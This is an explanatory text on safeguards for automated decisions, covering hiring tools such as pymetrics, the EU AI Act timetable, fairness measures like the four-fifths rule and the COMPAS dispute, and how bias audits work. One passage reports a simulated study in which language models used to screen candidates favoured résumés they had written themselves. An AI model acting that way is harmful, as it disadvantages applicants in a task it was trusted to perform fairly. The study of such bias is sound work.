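# Transparency, bias reduction and human oversight as safeguards for automated decisions

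## Automated decisions and the three safeguards proposed for them

An automated decision system is software that produces a score, ranking, classification or recommendation which an organisation uses to decide about a person. Employers use these systems to screen job applicants, banks to grant or refuse loans, landlords to choose tenants, public agencies to assess benefit claims, and courts to weigh whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail. Usually one party, the developer, builds the system and another, the deployer, uses it to decide about people. For example, an employer that buys a screening tool from a software company is a deployer.

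Automated decision systems can disadvantage people without anyone intending or noticing it. Lawmakers, researchers and companies commonly propose three safeguards: make the system visible and explain its decisions, test it for bias and reduce any bias found, and keep a human in charge. How much each safeguard can achieve depends on where in the process the problem starts.

### One application, from data to decision

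Between 2018 and 2022, the company pymetrics screened job applicants for large employers. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained its records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. These records document the path of a single application unusually well.

The employer sends each job applicant to the pymetrics website to play 12 or 16 online games. The games measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. The applicant's play becomes a long list of numbers, called features, which are the system's input.

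By then pymetrics has already trained a model for the position. Training means giving software examples with known answers and letting it find the combination of features that best separates one answer from the other. Here the positive examples were the gameplay of at least 50 people who already worked in the role, and the negative examples were random profiles from the company's database. The model converts the new applicant's features into a score between 0 and 1. In the version that Bommasani and colleagues analysed, a score above 0.5 meant "recommend" and a score below it meant "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications were not recommended.

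The employer's recruiters made the final choice of whom to interview. But each position drew 2,404 applications on average, far too many to read, so Bommasani and colleagues count "do not recommend" as a rejection. This is an assumption, since their records include recommendations but not hires, though it is reasonable given the number of applications.

Some automated systems, such as spam filters, act alone, while others advise a person who then decides, as when a bank employee consults a computer's credit assessment. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) argued in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, that this difference matters less for discrimination than one might expect, because people may simply follow the computer's advice (automation bias). The European Commission's *Employment* guidance makes a similar point about tools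 that rank candidates. Recruiters may be free to override the ranking, but it remains a primary input to their decision.

### Where bias can enter

Someone first has to decide what the system should predict. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, that a computer cannot search for a "good" employee until a person has defined "good" in measurable terms. Reasonable people will disagree about the definition, and each one can affect groups differently. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background tend to live further from work, that definition puts them at a disadvantage even when they do the job better. The pymetrics target is resemblance to current staff, so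 a trait that happens to be common among those staff can raise a candidate's score whether or not it helps anyone do the work.

Training examples can also introduce bias. In the 1980s a British medical school built a program to sort applicants, based on admission files from earlier years. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the human selectors had done so. Accurate data can also cause harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Amazon's hiring tool, which became public in 2018 and whose training data were an accurate record of an unjust world.

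Training examples may also leave people out. The same book cites the best-known measurement of this, a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face classifiers misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The developers had built their training sets from the faces that were easiest to find. In hiring, an employer with few older staff has few examples of older people who excel. Barocas and Selbst point out that if older people's credentials differ from those of their younger colleagues, the model is unlikely to give them due weight.

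Deleting race or sex from the data rarely removes bias, because other features act as proxies for them. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) lists postcode, university and use of language among these proxies. When Amazon removed gendered terms from its tool, the model still picked up other proxies. The company Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors of whether an employee would quit. It dropped the feature, knowing that residential segregation links distance to race, but other companies kept it.

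Data can act as a proxy for a demographic trait without any obvious link to it. The pymetrics games do not overtly contain demographic information, and the company tried to remove bias from every model. But Bommasani and colleagues found that 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, meaning that their impact ratio (their selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate) was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions. The finding is based on the minority of applicants who stated their race, and it does not show which features of play accounted for the difference.

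Past decisions also feed back into later data. Police who patrol one neighbourhood more heavily record more crime there, and a model trained on those records will direct them back there. In hiring, rejected applicants can't show that the rejection was a mistake, so the next round of training data contains only the people the system accepted. Language models have added a new feedback loop. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) simulated employers who used a language model to choose four of ten candidates for interview. An unbiased choice would on average include two human-written résumés and two written by that same model. The three models tested, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.3-70B, systematically favoured their own writing. Those models are now old and the hiring was simulated, but this bias gives an advantage to applicants who have access to the model an employer uses.

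The choice of cut-off also changes the ratio between two groups' pass rates, even when the model stays the same. Suppose two groups' scores follow the same bell curve, except that one group's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower. With the cut-off at the higher group's average, 50% of that group and 38% of the other pass, a ratio of 0.76. If the cut-off is one standard deviation higher, the shares are 16% and 10%, a ratio of 0.61. If it is one standard deviation below the higher group's average, the ratio is 0.90.

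Some problems arise outside the software. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency where analysts search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue. The process has seven stages. An analyst turns the employer's wishes into filters and keywords, and nobody documents the choice. The platform returns some profiles and keeps no record of those it left out. The analyst then picks a shortlist without a formal protocol. Across about 497,000 records, women and men did equally well overall, but for mid-salary jobs women were shortlisted at 0.786 times the rate of men. The data did not include skills or experience, so the audit could not determine how much of that gap reflected qualifications. It also could not cleanly separate the platform's contribution from the analysts'.

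*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes hiring tools that combine components from several vendors, which makes it hard to isolate the source of a bias.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Discrimination law prohibits two kinds of discrimination involving protected characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of such a characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. European law draws a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

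Using a model that subtracts points for being a woman is disparate treatment. So is deliberately seeking out a proxy to conceal discrimination, though Barocas and Selbst worried less about this because unintended discrimination is likely to be far more common and easier to overlook. Most of the routes described above lead to disparate impact. In the United States, a disparate impact claim has three steps. The applicant shows that the practice disadvantages one group more than others, and the employer replies that it is job-related and necessary to the business. The applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another rule that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups.

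Accurate proxies are hard to challenge under disparate impact law. If distance from work does predict who will quit, the employer can readily defend using it by pointing to the model's accuracy, a defence that is weaker for a less accurate model. The legal basis for these challenges is also less secure since Executive Order 14281 of 2025 put disparate impact liability under scrutiny by the US federal government, although an executive order cannot repeal a statute.

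The two concepts also conflict. Cofone states in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* that a developer must ignore the protected characteristic to avoid disparate treatment but take it into account to avoid disparate impact. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, trace this conflict to two theories of the law's purpose. In one, the law exists to forbid sorting people by protected traits, and in the other, to end the subordination of disadvantaged groups. Testing a system for bias raises the same problem, because the test requires data on the traits that the system should not use.

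### Which failure each safeguard should catch

Disclosure and explanation address errors that persist because outsiders cannot see them. Disclosure means telling the public, a regulator or a customer that a system exists and how it works. An explanation gives one person the reasons for one decision, often in a notice that the decision went against them (an adverse decision notice). A loan applicant who learns that the bank counted a debt she has repaid can have the record corrected. An outsider who learns that a hiring model scores applicants higher for resembling current staff can dispute that target. But a single explanation would not show either of them that the system rejects one group more often, because it covers only one applicant's result.

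Bias testing compares outcomes or errors between groups. It is well suited to detecting the effects of proxies, skewed samples and badly placed cut-offs, even when every individual decision looks sensible. If a test finds a gap, the developer can change the data, the model or the cut-off. Bias testing does little to help a person whom the system misjudged for reasons unrelated to any group.

The safeguard usually proposed for that person is human involvement, through oversight or review. Human oversight means that someone has the power to understand, correct or stop an automated decision before it takes effect, and human review means that someone re-examines the decision after the affected person objects. Both should catch cases that the data describe badly, such as a two-year employment gap caused by cancer treatment. Both also require time and attention, which are scarce when there are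 2,404 applications per position, and the people involved have their own biases.

The safeguards depend on one another, and in one case a lack of transparency weakened both bias reduction and human oversight. Galdón-Clavell reports that TalentClue's developer did not share its matching logic or any internal fairness tests with Barcelona Activa. Without this information, the agency could not properly test the ranking, and its analysts could not know what to correct for.

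### From the 1970s to "responsible AI"

All three ideas are older than machine learning in hiring. The German state of Hesse passed the first data protection law in 1970 out of concern about government computers. France's 1978 law went further by barring public bodies and companies from judging a person's conduct by automated processing alone and giving people the right to know and contest the reasoning behind results used against them. The European Union adopted the restriction on purely automated decisions in its 1995 Data Protection Directive and again in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

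American law addressed the matter market by market. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 required lenders to tell people when a credit report had counted against them, and the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gave rejected applicants the right to know the reasons. Bias testing comes from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not require diplomas and test scores that shut out Black workers and had no proven connection with the job. Federal guidelines issued in 1978 gave employers a numerical rule of thumb for spotting such effects.

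In the late 2010s these separate lines merged into non-binding lists of principles for "responsible" or "trustworthy" AI. Google and Microsoft issued theirs in 2018, and an EU expert group and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, followed in 2019. Transparency, fairness and human control recur across the lists.

### The EU AI Act and its timetable

The EU's AI Act of 2024 made much of this binding law. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. The Act bans practices that pose an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, and allows high-risk systems only if they meet strict requirements. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, must meet transparency requirements, and the Act leaves minimal-risk systems largely unregulated.

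Some high-risk systems are parts of products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The rest stand alone, and *Annex III* of the Act lists their uses, which include filtering job applications, scoring credit, deciding on public benefits, and helping the police assess the risk that someone will reoffend. A private landlord's choice of tenant is not on the list. The Act requires all three safeguards for high-risk systems: documentation and instructions for deployers, checks of the data for bias, and human oversight.

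Those duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation in the Official Journal of 24 July 2026 (available on EUR-Lex) postponed them. According to its preamble, technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up. The current schedule, including the other dates from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, is as follows.

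| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules and most other provisions |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-made sexual imagery without consent and child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

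If a high-risk system is on the market before its date in the table, the Act will cover it only once its design changes significantly, and the developer may keep selling copies of the same model. A hiring tool launched in 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for as long as its developer makes no significant changes to the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to the updated version of the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), only one of the missing standards, on quality management, had appeared between the postponement and October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

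## How bias in decisions is measured

An auditor measures bias by sorting people into groups and counting the outcomes in each group. Some measures depend only on who got the favourable outcome. Others also depend on whether the system was right, which requires knowing what happened later, such as whether a borrower repaid. Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system, and often no redesign will satisfy them all.

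### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get the favourable outcome, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hiring tool that considers 100 men and 100 women, and advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

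A ratio of 0.80 is exactly the threshold of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in the 1978 guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies. Under the EEOC (2024) edition, the agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. The tool in the example meets the threshold, but its ratio would have been 0.78 if it had advanced 39 women instead of 40.

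The agencies used the four-fifths rule to decide which employers to examine more closely. An employer with a ratio below 0.8 had to show that its test was valid, meaning that the results track job performance. Validation studies are expensive, so employers had a strong incentive to keep their ratios from falling below 0.8. Software developers now often treat the rule as the legal definition of discrimination, but *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) explains that it has never been one. In court, a ratio below 0.8 does not always establish a case, and an employer can still be found liable with a higher ratio.

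The guidelines may not last. In June 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel said in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects regardless of the employer's likely intent. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines, effective January 2027, but no final rule had appeared when the National Law Review described the plan. The impact ratio will remain in use even if the guidelines are rescinded, because New York City's law on hiring tools requires it.

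The ratio can also mislead when selection rates are very low or very high. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% of white and 73% of Black applicants. The first has a ratio of 0.75 and fails, although the gap is half a percentage point and it rejects both groups at almost the same rate. The second has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, although the gap is 17 points and it rejects Black applicants 2.7 times as often as white applicants. It therefore makes sense to report the gap in percentage points alongside the ratio.

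### Telling a gap from chance

If one firm hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and another hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, both have an impact ratio of 0.67, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Raghavan and Kim use this example to show that the rule ignores sample size. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated bias against men. With five jobs and ten applicants of each sex, that firm could not have passed, because even the most equal split possible, three to two, fails the rule.

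A significance test calculates how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise if the system treated both groups alike. By a common convention, the gap is statistically significant if this would happen less than 5% of the time. For small numbers, Fisher's exact test calculates the probability from every possible way of distributing the jobs. In the smaller firm, a lottery would always produce a gap at least as large as the real one, so the result is no evidence of bias.

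For larger groups, a z-test divides the gap by the amount it typically varies by chance:

z = (r₁ − r₂) / √[r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two selection rates, r is the rate for everyone together, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. A z above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The larger firm's z is 1.63, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 10% of the time. So even 100 applicants of each sex are too few for this gap to be significant, though 150 of each with the same rates would be enough. In the example of 50 men and 40 women, z is 1.42, also not significant.

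Without a significance test, false alarms are common. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool's underlying selection rate is 20% for both, one sex's observed selection rate will be less than four-fifths of the other's about four times in ten. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, published soon after the rule appeared, found that the rule could produce large errors, both flagging fair procedures and missing unfair ones.

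The result of a significance test depends heavily on the amount of data. With 20,000 men and 20,000 women, selection rates of 50% and 49% differ significantly, although the impact ratio is 0.98. With very few applicants, even a seriously biased tool can produce no significant result. Courts therefore consider both the size of a gap and its significance.

### Scores instead of yes or no

Many systems produce a score and leave the cut-off to the deployer, so they have no single selection rate to compare. For these systems, New York City chose to compare the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144* that this comparison can hide large gaps. They work at Holistic AI, a company with a commercial interest in auditing, but their argument is easy to check.

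Suppose the scores of two groups both follow a bell curve centred on 50, with a standard deviation of 6 in the first group and 14 in the second. Half of each group scores above 50, so the ratio between the groups' shares above the median is 1. An employer who interviews only people scoring above 60 would select about 5% of the first group and 24% of the second, a ratio of 0.2.

Filippi and colleagues also examined ten models from a recruitment company, with scores for 77,460 candidates. They checked each model by sex and by ethnicity. In three of these 20 comparisons, the model passed the median test but failed the four-fifths rule for at least one group at the company's real cut-off of 50. They propose instead either averaging the impact ratio over all possible cut-offs or reporting the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. Both methods work better if the auditor knows roughly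 how many candidates the employer will reject.

Measuring bias at any cut-off does not show what happens when recruiters work down a ranked list until they fill the job. Raghavan and Kim warn that a tool can pass a bias test at the first screening stage while its ranking still favours one group in later decisions.

### Error rates and calibration

Unlike selection rates, four other measures take into account whether the decisions were correct. They are easiest to explain for a system that flags people as likely to do something unwelcome, such as commit another crime or fail to repay a loan.

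- **False positive rate:** among people who do not have the predicted outcome, the share the system wrongly flags.
- **False negative rate:** among people who do have the outcome, the share the system fails to flag.
- **Positive predictive value (PPV):** among the people the system flags, the share who have the outcome. If it is the same for every group, the system has predictive parity.
- **Calibration:** among people with the same score, the same share of each group has the outcome. A stricter version also requires the score to equal that share, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome.

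The false positive and false negative rates measure how often predictions were wrong among people with a given actual outcome, while positive predictive value (PPV) and calibration measure how often the outcome occurred among people with a given prediction or score. In hiring, a positive prediction favors the applicant, so the error that hurts an applicant is a false negative.

All four measures require the true outcome, which employers never learn for the applicants they reject. This is partly why audits of hiring tools usually rely on selection rates, and why the best-known dispute over error rates comes from criminal justice.

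### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a tool from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a test of the tool that journalists published in May 2016. The journalists obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a new offense as reoffending if it occurred within two years and led to a jail booking, excluding minor matters such as traffic tickets. They treated defendants as flagged if they scored 5 or above, which Northpointe labels medium or high risk.

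| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |
| Base rate (share who reoffended) | 51% | 39% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did, it failed to flag white defendants far more often than Black defendants.

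Northpointe replied that a flag meant much the same thing for both groups, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants went on to reoffend. A separate group of researchers argued that calibration was the right test and that COMPAS passed it. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the same data and confirmed both that the scores were approximately calibrated by race and that the error rates were unequal at every cut-off. Some critics had said that ProPublica's cut-off was too low, but when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above as flags, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives.

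*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had assembled its two-year sample incorrectly, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes the PPVs but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. A more serious problem is that arrests depend on policing as well as on crime, so the base rates in the table may reflect both. None of the four measures would reveal this, because all of them are calculated as if arrest records were an accurate record of crime.

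COMPAS was also less well calibrated by sex than by race. Among defendants rated high risk, 61.2% of men but 47.5% of women reoffended within two years. A judge who read the label the same way for both would have overestimated the women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that the disagreement over COMPAS follows from arithmetic, using only the definitions of the measures. The proof starts with a group of N people with base rate p.

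1. The number who have the outcome is pN. The system flags a share (1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate, so the number of correct flags is pN(1 − FNR).
2. PPV is the share of all flags that are correct. For every correct flag there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, and the number of wrong flags is pN(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The false positive rate, FPR, is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of people without the outcome, which is (1 − p)N.

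N cancels out, leaving:

**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)**

If two groups have the same PPV and false negative rate, only the first factor can differ between them, and it depends entirely on the base rate. Suppose each group has 2,000 people, a PPV of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.3.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 1,000 | 400 |
| Correct flags | 700 | 280 |
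| Wrong flags | 175 | 70 |
| People without the outcome | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

An innocent member of the first group is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of the second, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups (the positive predictive value, or PPV, is the same) and the system misses the same share of true cases in each. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 4.4% without changing its PPV, the system would have to miss 82.5% of that group's true cases instead of 30%.

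By the same formula, the base rates in ProPublica's COMPAS data would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.6 times that for white defendants even if PPVs and false negative rates had been equal. The actual ratio was 1.9, so base rates explain most of the gap but not all of it.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores, without assuming any cut-off, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They set three conditions. First, the scores must be calibrated within each group, in the stricter sense. Second, people who have the outcome must get the same average score in both groups. Third, people who do not have the outcome must also get the same average score in both groups. The last two conditions extend equal error rates to scores.

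A short calculation shows why the conditions clash. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. Then py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to:

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both groups only when y = 1 and x = 0. The system then gives a score of 1 to everyone who has the outcome and 0 to everyone who does not.

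All three conditions can hold together only if the system predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Equal base rates make this possible but don't guarantee it. One way to meet all three is then to give everybody the same score, which is useless for telling people apart. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The conflict is therefore mild when base rates are similar and becomes severe as they move far apart. Better data can reduce it by making predictions more accurate, but predicting human behaviour perfectly is not realistic.

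There is one more exception for yes-or-no flags. A system that never flags anyone wrongly has a false positive rate of zero in every group, whatever the base rates, but it would usually have to miss many true cases.

The theorems apply equally to human judgement. A judge who estimates risk without a computer faces the same trade-off, which is harder to see because nobody has recorded the estimates.

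### Choosing a measure

A system can rarely satisfy every measure, so someone has to decide which one matters most, and that depends on a value judgment about which errors are worse and who should bear them. A defendant who would not have reoffended cares about the false positive rate. A judge who has to act on a risk score cares about calibration, because without it the same score means different levels of risk for different people. Potential victims have a stake in the false negative rate.

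Chouldechova illustrates the effect of unequal error rates with a simple policy that gives flagged defendants a longer penalty than others. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. If judges had added ten days in jail every time COMPAS flagged a defendant, Black defendants who did not reoffend would have spent about two days longer in jail on average than white defendants who did not.

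The right measure also depends on what the system is for. Some probation services use risk scores to decide who gets extra support. In that case a flag can be a benefit, and a high false negative rate means a group is missing out on help. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates a natural goal in hiring and university admissions, but hard to justify for predicting crime. Equal rates there would mean flagging the same share of each group even if the groups reoffended at different rates.

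There is a reasonable case for prioritizing calibration whenever a person will read the score, since an uncalibrated score gives that person a reason to treat the groups differently. But prioritizing calibration does not settle whether to use the score at all, or what should happen to the people it flags. Each false positive does much less harm if a court responds to a high score with a reminder about the hearing date than if it responds with jail. Changing the consequences of a flag can therefore reduce harm more than choosing a different measure.

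### Combinations of characteristics

A system can look fair when its decisions are compared by race and by sex separately, yet still disadvantage people of a particular race and sex.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Selection rate, both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 45% |
| Black applicants | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 40% |
| Selection rate, both races | 45% | 40% | |

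The impact ratio is 0.89 for both women and Black applicants, so both comparisons pass the four-fifths rule. But Black women are selected at a rate of 30%, against 50% for the most successful groups, a ratio of 0.6. The face classifiers that Buolamwini and Gebru tested had the same kind of problem. The rule as written refers to "any race, sex, or ethnic group" and does not mention combinations of these.

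Testing every combination is the obvious remedy, but it brings back the problem of small samples and multiplies the number of tests. Even when the system treats groups alike, on average one in 20 comparisons will look significant at the 5% level by chance. The impact ratio is particularly vulnerable to chance because its denominator is the highest rate of any group. With many small groups, one is likely to have a high rate by luck, which makes the others look worse. An auditor can reduce these problems by pooling several years of data, setting a minimum group size, or using a stricter significance threshold when there are many comparisons. However, a minimum group size excludes the smallest minorities from the audit.

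### When nobody recorded race

All of these measures require knowing which group each person belongs to. Many applicants decline to state their race, and US lenders generally may not ask for it outside mortgage lending. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing demographic data could change the conclusions of many published New York audits.

One common substitute is to estimate race from a person's surname and address. The method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with census figures on how people with a given surname describe their race. It then adjusts the odds according to the neighbourhood:

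odds for this person = odds for the surname × (odds in the neighbourhood / odds in the country)

In a simplified example, a country is 15% Black and 85% white, and half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. Someone with that surname who lives in a neighbourhood that is 60% Black has an estimated 89% probability of being Black. In a neighbourhood that is 5% Black, the estimate is 23%. The formula assumes that, within each race, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

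The estimate is often wrong about individuals. The method will probably label a Black person with a common surname in a mostly white area as white. If such mistakes are random, they mix the groups and make a gap look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 50% of white and 38% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.76. If 20% of the people the method labels Black are white, and 10% of those it labels white are Black, the measured approval rates are 48.8% for white applicants and 40.4% for Black applicants. The measured ratio is 0.83, so the lender appears to pass the four-fifths rule even though its true ratio is below 0.8.

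Mistakes in estimating race from surname and neighbourhood are unlikely to be random. The people labelled Black live disproportionately in segregated neighbourhoods. If they also have lower incomes than other Black applicants, the measured gap may be larger than the true one. An auditor can avoid labels by counting someone as, say, 0.89 of a Black applicant and 0.11 of a white one. This helps, but it is accurate only if Black and white applicants with the same surname and neighbourhood have the same chance of approval. If the lender treats them differently, this method will understate the gap. Estimated race is useful for finding systems to investigate further, but a ratio near 0.8 based on it is weak evidence either way.

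### The objection that groups are the wrong unit

Another criticism is that all these statistics describe groups, while unfairness happens to individuals. An employer could reject well-qualified women, hire the same number of women at random, and achieve an impact ratio of 1. The selection rates would not show that the rejected women had been wronged. Computer scientists have proposed an alternative called individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly.

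The Office of Legal Counsel makes this criticism on legal grounds. It argues that the employment discrimination statute guarantees equal treatment, not equal outcomes, and that judging employers by group statistics pushes them to discriminate against individuals. It cites New Haven, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had outperformed others. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination.

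The criticism is right that equal numbers do not prove fair treatment. Error rates partly address this problem because they compare people with the same true outcome. In the example above, the employer's false negative rate would be higher for women than for men, but no one can measure it. Individual fairness is also difficult to apply because someone has to define which people are similar. People disagree, for example, about whether an applicant with a career gap for cancer treatment is similar to one without a gap.

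Group statistics can also reveal unfairness that no single case could. When a company rejects one qualified woman, neither she nor a court can tell whether the cause was bias or bad luck. A pattern across thousands of applicants can distinguish the two. As for New Haven, a gap in results does not oblige an employer to discard a test, since Raghavan and Kim emphasise that showing such a gap is only the first step in a disparate impact case.

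## How an algorithm is audited for bias

Besides calculating selection rates or error rates, a bias audit requires deciding which system to test, obtaining data, judging the results and reporting them. The choices made in each of these steps can change the conclusion.

### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

Auditors differ in how much they depend on the company whose system they test. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) distinguish three types.

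| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The company, from its own staff | The company |
| Commissioned audit | The company, from outside firms | The company |
| Independent audit | A regulator, newsroom, university or charity | That organisation or its funders |

Cen and Alur use "external" for commissioned auditors only, but other writers use it for independent ones as well.

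Internal auditors can see the whole system and raise a problem before launch, but their employer wants to sell the product. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites 2020 research which found that vendors' claims of reduced bias often did not match any technically defensible definition of fairness. Commissioned auditors are further removed from the company, but may want it to hire them again. Independent auditors don't have these conflicts of interest, but often have to rely on whatever information they can get. ProPublica's journalists, for example, tested COMPAS using county records.

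### The steps of an audit

Suppose a retailer commissions an audit of software that scores applicants for shop jobs. The auditor first decides whether to examine only the software or also the filters that recruiters apply beforehand and the choices they make afterwards. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, recommend starting with a questionnaire or staff interviews. They work for BABL AI, a company that audits hiring tools.

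The criteria come next, and they specify the groups to compare, the measure to use and the result that counts as a failure. Lam and colleagues want each criterion to be precise enough for an auditor to say unambiguously whether the tool meets it. Their own criteria for hiring tools go beyond statistics and also require the company to have assessed the tool's risks and made someone with real influence over changes to the product responsible for bias.

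The auditor and the retailer then agree on access and data. The auditor needs to know which jobs and dates the records cover, and how the retailer learned each applicant's sex and race. The tests also need a definition of the favourable outcome, since the impact ratio for interview invitations can differ from the ratio for job offers. Lam and colleagues give the example of software that displays candidates over several pages, where recruiters are much more likely to contact those on the first page. In that case it makes sense to compare how often each group reaches the first page.

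An auditor can run the tests or check the evidence from tests the company ran, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. Lam and colleagues favour checking the company's tests, because auditors who run their own may not judge them impartially. But they concede that having auditors run the tests may protect better against rubber-stamping. Rubber-stamping seems the greater danger when the company has a stake in the result.

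The findings should give the size of each gap, the uncertainty around it and a verdict on each criterion. If the tool fails, the developer repairs it and the auditor tests it again. Ideally, the auditor doesn't also sell the repair, because it would then be checking its own work. Finally, the auditor publishes a report with the result for each criterion and an overall opinion. But Lam and colleagues say that most audits remain unpublished, often because the client's contract requires confidentiality.

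### What different kinds of access can establish

With the least intrusive form of access, the auditor sends inputs to the system and records the outputs. Cen and Alur call this black-box access and consider it the minimum for a meaningful audit. Because the auditor controls the inputs, if changing only the applicant's name consistently changes the score, the difference comes from the system. The method can be used before launch, does not expose the company's code and can be reused on other tools. But outputs alone do not show why the system responds as it does, what its developers intended or what happened to real applicants.

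Historical decision data can show what happened to real applicants. Bommasani and colleagues needed pymetrics' records to find the positions with adverse impact, because that impact depended on who applied and how they played the games. Causes are harder to establish from such data because the records may, as in Barcelona, combine the software's choices with those of staff, or leave out applicants' experience and the profiles the software did not select.

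To find the source of a gap between groups, an auditor usually needs access to the model, the training data and the staff. The model may show which features lower a group's scores, and the training data may show that the group is missing. Staff can explain why they chose the target and whether they tried a less discriminatory alternative. Partial access also helps. For example, access to a model's scores can reveal that one approved applicant received a probability of 95% and another 51%, a difference the approvals conceal. Full access is expensive, raises concerns about trade secrets and personal data, and is hard to repeat across many tools. Auditors with full access still need to test the outputs, because nobody can reliably predict a complex model's behavior from its code.

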